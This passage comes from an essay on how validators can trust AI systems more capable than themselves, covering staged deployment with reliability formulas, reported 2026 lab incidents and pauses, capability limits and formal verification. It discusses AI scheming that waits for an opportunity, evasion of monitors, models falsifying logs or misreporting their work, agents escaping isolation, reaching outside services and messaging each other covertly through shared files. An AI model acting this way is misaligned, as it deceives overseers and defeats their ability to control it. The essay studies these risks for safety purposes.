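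Some evidence supports this reply. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when one added line presented the task as part of a benchmark. This simple comparison was enough to show that its behaviour depended on the situation, but apparently nobody had set out to teach the model to behave differently in benchmarks. A system also may not need to practise waiting for an opportunity. If it has a goal that its operators would oppose and understands its own position, it could work out that it should wait, much as a dishonest accountant doesn't need failed thefts to learn not to steal during an audit.

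Training may also hide a model's tendency to misbehave without removing it. If developers train a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, it may learn to behave well or to misbehave only when it is less likely to be caught. Either would produce a cleaner record. OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty when o3 falsified logs less often after further training.

The reply therefore works best for systems that are still poor at judging their opportunities. It gives validators good reason to look for failed attempts and to take any they find very seriously. But it weakens as a system gets better at predicting what its validators will notice, so it offers the least reassurance about a system smarter than they are.

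A long record is still useful when a system will keep doing the same work with the same powers, because misbehaviour would be no more likely to succeed than before. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would behave on the first day it could move a company's money without anyone being able to stop it. Increasing its powers in small steps would reveal a scheming system only if it misbehaved before the last step.

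## Staged deployment

No airliner makes enough test flights to show that its software will never cause a crash, yet regulators certify new types, and most turn out to have low accident rates. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that certification works because regulators begin with some confidence that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and the fleet then grows slowly enough for early flights to support the case for later ones. AI companies now release their models in stages for a similar reason.

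### The chance of surviving n demands

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. This requirement concerns how the software behaves when it runs, but assessors spend most of their effort reading specifications and code, and they do more of this work when more depends on the software. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for a much less critical level. Rushby and colleagues argue that the extra work makes assessors more confident that the software has no fault that could cause a failure of the severity in question.

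They express the chance of getting through n independent demands without a failure as

p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)^n.

Here p_nf is the probability that the system has no relevant fault, and p_F|f is the probability that a system with such a fault fails on each demand. The first term doesn't contain n because a system without a fault survives any number of demands. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows because a system with a fault could fail on each demand.

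Suppose p_nf, the probability that the system has no fault, is 0.99, and a faulty system would fail once in 10,000 demands on average. The chance of no failure is 99.9% over a thousand demands, 99.4% over 10,000 and 99.0% over 100,000, and it stays at 99% even over a billion. If validators knew only that a system fails once in a billion demands on average, its chance of surviving a billion demands would be just 37%. Over a long enough life, a high probability of having no fault therefore gives a better chance of survival than a tiny failure rate.

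### Bootstrapping

Validators rarely know how often a faulty system would fail, but a clean record rules out the faults that cause frequent failures. Suppose the system has already survived r demands, and n is the total it will have faced by the end of the next stage. Its chance of completing that stage without a failure is

[p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − q)^n] / [p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − q)^r],

where q is the value of p_F|f that makes the answer lowest. This is the same cautious choice of prior as in conservative Bayesian inference. Rushby and colleagues found that if p_nf is above 0.9, even this worst case is well above the floor, provided that r is more than a tenth of n. For each demand the system has survived, the next stage can therefore add up to nine more.

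Flight tests before certification might provide a thousand flights, far too few to justify confidence in the 100 million to a billion flights that a successful type might make in its lifetime. But Rushby and colleagues point out that regulators initially need confidence only about the first six months or so, when few aircraft are in service. Ten aircraft flying five times a day would make 9,000 flights in 180 days, bringing the total to 10,000. If none of them fails, that record supports a larger fleet for the next period, a process Rushby and colleagues call bootstrapping. If each stage multiplies the total by ten, a thousand flights become a billion after six stages.

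Each stage reduces the risk only slightly. With p_nf at 0.99, the worst possible fault in the first stage causes a failure about once in 3,900 demands. It has a 77% chance of escaping notice in the first thousand demands and a 90% chance of causing a failure in the next 9,000. Since there is only about a 1% chance that the system has such a fault, the chance of a failure during the stage is about 0.7%, compared with 1% if regulators had approved all billion demands at once. If each stage only doubles the total number of demands, the chance of a failure per stage falls to about 0.25%, but the system then needs 20 stages to reach a billion.

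Staging also can't change the chance that the system will get through all one billion demands without failing, because it doesn't change the system. It does let people find many faults while the fleet is small and halt the deployment before those faults do more harm. Rarer faults will still surface late. With tenfold stages, the last stage contains 90% of the demands, and a fault that causes a failure once in 500 million demands has about an 82% chance of reaching that stage undetected.

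Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini later developed bootstrapping for self-driving cars. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, their method bases each stage of deployment on a cautious lower bound on the chance of no failure over a limited future period, the "confidence horizon". Each clean stage extends the horizon. As a rough illustration using the formula above, validators who put p_nf at 0.9 and want at least a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage can add about three demands for each one survived. A thousand clean demands would justify 3,000 more and, if those were also clean, the total of 4,000 would justify another 12,000.

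### Where the initial confidence comes from

The floor is only as reliable as the value of p_nf, and operation alone can't establish that value. Suppose validators start with p_nf at 90%, and the fault they worry about would cause a failure once in a billion demands. After a million clean demands, the probability that the system has no fault rises only to 90.01%, because a system with that fault would almost certainly have a clean record too. If they start with no confidence that the system is free of faults, the formula gives no floor, and a clean record of any length guarantees nothing about the next stage.

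Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate p_nf for aircraft software. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a set of objectives would ever fail because of a certain kind of flaw. They could also count how many such systems have been in long use without failing that way. Both methods have weaknesses, and Rushby and colleagues propose them as experiments to test whether the estimates fit the theory and whether certifiers find it plausible. The theory offers a possible justification for aircraft certification, but they don't prove that it explains why certification has worked.

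For AI models, both methods are much weaker. Nobody can trace a model's billions of learned numbers back to written requirements, and no group of similar systems has been in use for decades. All large models also make mistakes, so for ordinary errors p_nf is practically zero. Validators can hope for a high value only if they define the fault narrowly, for example as a hidden aim that would lead the system to take control from its operators. They would then need evidence about the system's inner workings or how training shapes its aims, which a clean record can't provide.

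### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI used to expect human-level AI to arrive in a single jump. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a language model weak by later standards. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and wants to learn how to make each one safe by observing how people use the one before it. If a model becomes too risky for general release, OpenAI may restrict it to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release only the tools the model has developed. The company concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

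In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The fullest account is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards must pass a review.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find gaps in the isolation. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of past coding work. Before public release, it runs more tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. For its most capable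 models, it also brings in outside testers.

These stages have already caught problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work on one task for a long time. This persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Limited internal use revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, before the public had the model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and began monitoring the whole course of a task.

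Two months later, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

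The decision shows that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a commercially important release. But the testers could see that this model was more deceptive than the last one. If it had been better at deception, they might have rated it less deceptive. Zeff also reports that OpenAI will now concentrate on making future models safer and expects them to be even more capable, so the next model it releases may be a larger step up from the last public one.

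### Conditions for learning from early stages

Early stages make later ones safer only if failures appear quickly, do limited harm, can be reversed, and aren't delayed until a later stage. Waymo's freeway failures largely met these conditions, since they were visible and harmless, the company could take its cars off the freeway, and there was no reason to expect the cars to conceal the problem. Each condition is harder to meet with a system smarter than the people and programs monitoring it.

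An incident in September 2026 shows how quickly OpenAI can notice some failures. An agent in training, working on a task that involved searching for information, exploited a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours.

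The monitors could catch this because the agent wasn't supposed to have an internet connection. If a smarter system wrote code with a flaw that no reviewer could recognise, the failure might not appear for months. Counting demands can then be very misleading. A model that handles a million tasks a day would complete its first thousand in about a minute and a half. In the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to stop its agent, it would complete about 104,000, enough to pass through the first two tenfold stages. For a system like this, each stage has to last at least as long as failures take to appear, no matter how many tasks it has completed.

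A small stage also does not necessarily limit harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking skills and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during tests.

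In these cases, the harm reached outsiders before the public had any access. Early stages have few users, but those users may give a model more computing power than the public ever will. OpenAI's researchers once set 10,000 agents to work together on a single mathematical problem. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how much damage a model could do at each stage.

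OpenAI has worked on reversibility by making its models easier to stop. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop output if it fails. This helps a great deal with a runaway job, but it doesn't undo a break-in or retrieve information that a model has already sent out. The order to stop also wouldn't reach a copy that a model had made of itself on someone else's computers. The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to act, and if a system can make its actions look harmless, that decision may come too late or never.

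The hardest condition to check is that failures aren't delayed until later stages. Rushby and colleagues assume that a faulty system has the same chance of failing on every demand. A system planning a treacherous turn might have no chance of failing in the first five stages and a high chance in the sixth, when it has enough power to succeed. Five stages without a failure then wouldn't change the probability that the system is scheming.

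The formula's floor still holds in this case, because a system without the fault is not delaying a failure until later. If validators had good reason to put p_nf at 0.99, with scheming counted among the faults, they could still expect at least a 99% chance of no failure. But the clean record no longer raises that probability above the floor. The smarter the system is compared with its monitors, the more the case for each new stage depends on how confident validators were before the first stage.

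Some faults emerge only at a later stage, even without any scheming. In the July incident, agents that were supposed to be separate from one another exchanged messages by leaving files in a shared software service. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this behaviour. Other effects may appear only when thousands of agents, or millions of users, interact.

### Pauses and waiting periods

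In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began slowing pre-release work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. After the September incident, it stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, while engineers investigated and added blocks at two independent levels. By then, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any such training run.

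Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. Anthropic is using it mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

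Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company considers this an experiment. Amodei calls it a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

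A gate is sensible here because a model with a hidden fault that helps to design its successor may pass the fault on, or weaken the tests that the successor has to pass. The people running the next stage would then be relying on work by the system they were supposed to be checking. A 14-day wait gives testers a chance to catch problems that appear in that time, which probably include many kinds of unauthorised action. It offers little protection against a fault that takes months to show or that the testers can't recognise.

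A pause gives people time to gather evidence or improve safeguards, so its value depends on how much they can do before it ends. Six weeks may be enough to make model weights considerably harder to steal. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

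Amodei believes that a full halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But people can usually recognise those systems' failures, so the safeguards' success gives limited support to the same claim about much more capable systems.

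### Limiting the step in capability

Bootstrapping limits how fast one system's exposure can grow. But AI developers keep replacing their systems, and each replacement starts with no record of its own. A developer could follow the tenfold rule with every model and still make a dangerous jump in capability from one model to the next.

Smaller jumps would keep each new model closer to those people already have experience with, but they also mean more models. If each model has a 1% chance of a catastrophic fault, the chance that at least one model has such a fault is about 10% for ten models and about 18% for 20. If halving each jump also halves the risk from each model, the total risk stays roughly the same. Smaller jumps therefore reduce the total risk only if validators learn enough from each model to make the next one safer, or to stop before building it.

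On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed to limit these jumps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that there is reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. It sets out two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both in full.

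Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want all frontier developers to share the limits, because otherwise the cautious ones would fall behind. They say that OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position.

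#### Perplexity as a measure

To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each next piece of text before seeing it. If P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_N are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is usually

(P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(−1/N).

A lower score is better. A model that predicts every piece with certainty scores 1, while one that always guesses among ten equally likely pieces scores 10.

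*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. Ordinary perplexity can't be below 1, so these figures must be on a different scale, perhaps the average number of bits needed to encode each character. As the score fell, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert-level hacking and results on open mathematical problems. A small change in the score can therefore correspond to a very large change in what a model can do, and nobody can predict which skill will come with the next small fall.

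Companies can calculate perplexity automatically, without experts to judge the model's work, so it can still serve as a common measure when a model is smarter than its validators. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it to make progress in pretraining more visible. But developers can make a model much more capable after pretraining, by training it further, giving it better tools or running many copies together. Better tools and instructions greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results in a security test, although its ability to predict text hadn't changed. Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and the limits will probably have to rely heavily on those other measurements. A score for predicting text also has no obvious point at which a model becomes as smart as a person, or twice as smart.

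#### What the proposal leaves open

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Pachocki made a similar proposal a week earlier. He didn't name a first limit either, but he suggested that companies agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. Downes concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

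That is a fair description of what the proposal would currently require, but the idea is still useful because it directly addresses the gap between systems and their validators. If models could become more capable only as fast as methods for checking them improved, validators would always be judging a system only slightly beyond those they already understood.

It is hard to know when a model has reached the limit. If the first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor models, someone has to notice when monitoring stops working. A model that had learned to evade its monitors would produce few alerts, just as a well-behaved model would. Developers would therefore have to use weaker models to estimate the level at which monitoring will fail, and set the limit well below it.

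## Formal proof

Tests, track records and staged releases all rely on how a system has behaved so far, and a scheming system can behave well for as long as that helps it. A formal proof doesn't have this weakness. It is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a small program can check them one at a time. A proof that passes this check is equally sound whether an honest person or a dishonest system wrote it.

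### Checking a proof without following it

Suppose a proof has established that A is true and that A implies B. The rules then allow B to be added. A proof checker finds the two earlier lines and confirms that they have the right form. If either line is missing, it rejects the proof. The checker needs no information about what A and B mean, and it works the same way on ten lines or ten million.

A proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check, like the factors of a very large number. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. People need to understand that code, but not the system that wrote the proof, or even the proof itself.

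Unsafe systems can pass a safety test, but a proof checker accepts a false theorem only if the checker has a bug. A system smarter than its validators might look for such a bug, so it makes sense to run important proofs through a second checker written by different people.

Mathematicians now depend on such checks for proofs that no person had found. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. People had proved this local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions by 2019. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that on 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models completed a proof for every dimension. By the next day, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

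On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof about multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers). The usual method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Over several decades, mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the minimum to be 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's models had already found a method with exponent 9/4, and that the new proof shows no method can do better. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network until the network is smaller than another theorem allows.

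The written argument is 111 pages long. A group of outsiders rebuilt the Lean version from its 592 modules and ran it through two checkers, one written in C++ and the other in Rust. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), both checkers accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems, which didn't require anyone to follow the argument.

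OpenAI also published manuscripts that it had not put into Lean. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three of them, all in algebraic geometry, after someone found a sign error. An expert can easily miss one wrong sign in a hundred pages, but a proof checker stops at the first step that doesn't follow.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula applied the same idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Suppose a computer, the host, has to run a program from an untrusted source. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The program's author then sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy.

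Before running anything, the host goes through the program and works out exactly what would have to be true for it to be safe. If the program reads item i of a list with n items, numbered from 0, the host requires a proof that

0 ≤ i < n

whenever the program reaches that point, whatever input it receives. The host's checker then confirms that the author's proof establishes every such condition. If it doesn't, the host refuses to run the program.

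The host would reject a proof about a different program, because it derives the conditions to be proved from the code it is about to run. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program still obeys the policy. This arrangement suits outmatched validators because the author does all the difficult work, and a more capable author can prove more without making the host's job harder.

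However, the proof covers only the properties stated in the policy. For example, a payroll program proven never to read outside its own memory can still pay employees the wrong amount.

### Whether the statement means what people meant

Writing a better policy is harder than it looks. Suppose validators ask an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that the output is always in order. If the output is y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_m, the formal condition is

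y_i ≤ y_(i+1) for every i from 1 to m − 1.

A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this condition, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to be out of order. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it. If the validators add that the output must be as long as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. They have to require that every number appears in the output exactly as often as in the input. Any program that meets both this requirement and the original one sorts correctly, however it works.

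Proving this about real code is worthwhile. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) mentions that researchers using a proof tool found a bug in Python's and Java's sorting algorithms, which programmers had been using for years.

But even the complete specification leaves some things out. If the list contains names, a computer may compare them by their character codes, which puts every capital letter before every lowercase one, so "Zhang" comes before "adams". The proof is still correct, but the list is hard to use as a directory. A program that takes a year to finish would also meet the specification.

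An honest programmer given the one-line specification would still write an ordinary sorting program, because the programmer knows what people want from one. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept may first find a program that returns the empty list. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a rough measure of what people want can work well in normal conditions and fail once a system optimises for it, so the better the system is at planning, the more accurate its specification has to be.

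#### Reading the theorem

Mathematicians face the same problem when they read a machine-checked theorem. For the matrix result, OpenAI wrote the statement in a short file for a tool called Comparator, which confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore can't rely on an extra assumption, and people have to judge only whether the file states the intended theorem.

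Maier read the file and noticed that it allows programs to add, subtract and multiply, but not to divide, while the theorem in the manuscript also covers programs that divide. The difference barely matters to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent for infinite number systems. But a reader has to know Strassen's result to see that the omission is harmless.

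This is still much less work than checking the argument. For an earlier set of results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read, compared with 249 pages of manuscript. But readers need to know which statements they are relying on. OpenAI recently disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to settle the conjecture. OpenAI's papers also describe infinitely many such spaces, which the checked theorem doesn't cover.

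Go Check Yourself also tested for the kind of mistake in the sorting example. Part of the matrix proof is a theorem that any network of a certain kind needs at least a certain size to tell whether all the items in a list are different. If no such network could do this, the theorem would be true but worthless, just as an empty list is in order only because it has nothing in it. The group ruled this out by constructing such a network of manageable size and proving in Lean that it works.

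#### Whether the model fits

A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of the program and the machine that runs it. Bernardi and colleagues give an example with two almost identical programs that multiply together the whole numbers from 1 to 30. The Haskell version gives the correct answer, 265252859812191058636308480000000. The OCaml version gives 458793068007522304, because the calculation exceeds the maximum size of OCaml's ordinary whole numbers. A proof that the method is correct, using a model with numbers of unlimited size, would apply to the Haskell program but be misleading about the OCaml one.

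Models of the physical world can fail in the same way. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to predict how fluids move. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's model has proved these equations sometimes give a fluid infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. Lean certified the proof, so there is little doubt about the mathematics. A safety proof that relied on the equations in such cases would give no assurance about an actual pipe or wing.

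### Where verified software fails

Engineers have used formally verified software long enough to see what goes wrong with it. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into processor instructions. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the original code does. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert allowed Airbus to improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

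In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs. They compiled each program with different compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

Csmith also found mistakes in CompCert. Six were in the part that reads the original code, which had no proof at the time. Two came from the model of one processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith couldn't find a wrong translation, even after about six years of processor time. All the others had bugs in the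 middle stages of translation, which CompCert's proof covered.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return wrong answers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One system's proof relied on the network never delivering a message twice, but real networks sometimes do. The study found no errors in the verified protocols.

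These studies are strong evidence that proof works as its supporters say, because people searched hard for mistakes in the proved parts and found none. They also show that a capable AI system trying to defeat a verified program would look for a false assumption about the network rather than attack the proof.

For validators, a proof can supply the high initial confidence that staged deployment needs. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong, a 1% chance that the model doesn't fit and a 0.1% chance of a bug in the tools. If these are independent, the chance that all three are sound is

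0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.98.

Checking the proof again with another program reduces only the smallest of these doubts.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world, through a framework they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

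Proof-carrying code often doesn't need a model of the wider world because it deals with events inside a computer. But the harm from an AI system's output usually depends on what happens afterwards. If the system recommends a dose of medicine, for example, whether that dose is dangerous depends on the patient.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in a simple case. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves a plan safe for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

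(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for a plan of 1,000 steps and 37% for one of 10,000. The proof can't establish ε, because ε describes the fit between the model and the world. Validators would have to estimate it by observation, and the 3/p bound applies there as to any other test. At least the results wouldn't be distorted by a motive to behave well under observation, unless the validators let a scheming system build the model.

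#### The objection about harm

To prove that a system never causes harm, validators need a formal definition of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to write. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, the specification has to cover all the facts that might make advice harmful, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful would avoid some of these problems, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

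Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, and that having a system verify the meaning of its own outputs is computationally intractable even in simplified forms. A similar objection to software verification is that no method can verify every possible program. A supporter of formal verification, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that engineers don't need one, because they can design their programs to be easy to verify. This answers the objection for software but not for harm, because nobody can redesign the concept of harm to make it easier to formalise.

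Engineers can narrow the concept to a particular use. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ranked rules about collisions and lawful driving, with a smaller core set for a backup system to follow in unfamiliar conditions. This is practical because people already agree on most of what a car shouldn't do. No such list exists for a system that advises a government or runs a company.

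#### The objection about the world

Critics also doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, engineers would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework just moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather engineers list the dangers that concern them and examine each one directly.

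Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. If it correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a plan is safe at every temperature below 50, then the plan is safe whatever the exact temperature is. Models of people could work the same way. The model would give a range of things someone might do, and the verifier would have to show that the plan is safe for all of them.

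This works well when the range can be wide enough to cover what actually happens and still narrow enough to be useful. Bridge engineers, for example, design for loads greater than any they expect. It is much harder for a system that talks to people. If the model includes every possible response to a message, the verifier can't prove any message harmless, so the system can never send one. But if the designers leave out responses they think are impossible, a system that understands people better than its designers do may find a message that produces one. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, calls the claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible "risible", and thinks the approach suits only well-understood, closed domains.

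Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a system could carry out a complicated plan to seize power only if it could predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that validators would have such a model. It might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that nobody else can read or has reason to trust.

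*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites research in which learned models had measurable error. But accurate predictions would not be enough. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that mistakes in what a system observes, remembers or does can also lead to unsafe decisions, and that these mistakes can persist when the system updates its model.

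### Proofs about what the system makes

Some supporters of formal proof respond to these objections by narrowing the task from verifying the model to verifying its outputs. Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, agrees in a comment on Ammann's post that proving properties of a large language model directly probably isn't practical. He would let the model do any computation, as long as it produces both a solution and a proof that the solution meets a specification. A simple gatekeeper would check the proof before the solution could affect anything outside.

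Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark suggested that DNA synthesis machines should carry safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant a narrower proof. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That is much more realistic, since a program can compare a sequence with a list. But the board still has to judge the biology. If a system designs a protein that no biologist understands, the proof doesn't help the board decide whether to add it to the list.

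#### Verified code written by AI

Software is the product best suited to this approach. Researchers give an AI model a formal specification, the model writes a program and a proof, and a checker accepts or rejects them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,504 specifications in three verification languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Models have since become much better at writing Lean proofs, as the results on waves and matrices show, so these rates probably understate what they can do now.

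A low success rate would not make this method unsafe, because the checker rejects the model's failed programs and the developer loses only time and computing power. A developer could therefore use code from a system it doesn't trust at all, provided the specification covers everything that matters.

Sometimes a complete specification is easy to find. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many security flaws. Much of the specification is that the new program must behave like the old one, so nobody has to describe that behaviour from scratch. But the translation will preserve any mistakes in the old program that the specification doesn't exclude.

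Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. Conventional programs will not match machine learning at what it does best, such as open-ended conversation, so people will keep deploying systems without proofs.

#### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the networks themselves. One method tracks the range of values that each number inside the network could take. If x and y are both between 0 and 1, then x − y must be between −1 and 1. This range is always correct, but it can be far too wide. If x and y are equal for every input, their difference is always 0, but the method still gives a range of −1 to 1 because it tracks x and y separately. In a network with many layers, the ranges can become too wide to rule anything out.

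More precise methods track such connections but need far more computing. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with only 300 hidden units. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion learned numbers, much too large for such tools. He adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make their conclusions irrelevant to the real network.

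*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracy levels for small language-model-style networks that pick the largest number in a short list. The better the researchers understood how a network worked, the shorter their proofs could be. But the parts they couldn't explain contributed small errors, which added up.

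Even with a faster method, validators would need to define what to prove. They know what it means to pick the largest number, but no one has a formal definition of scheming that a verifier could check against a network's billions of parameters.

### Proof without understanding

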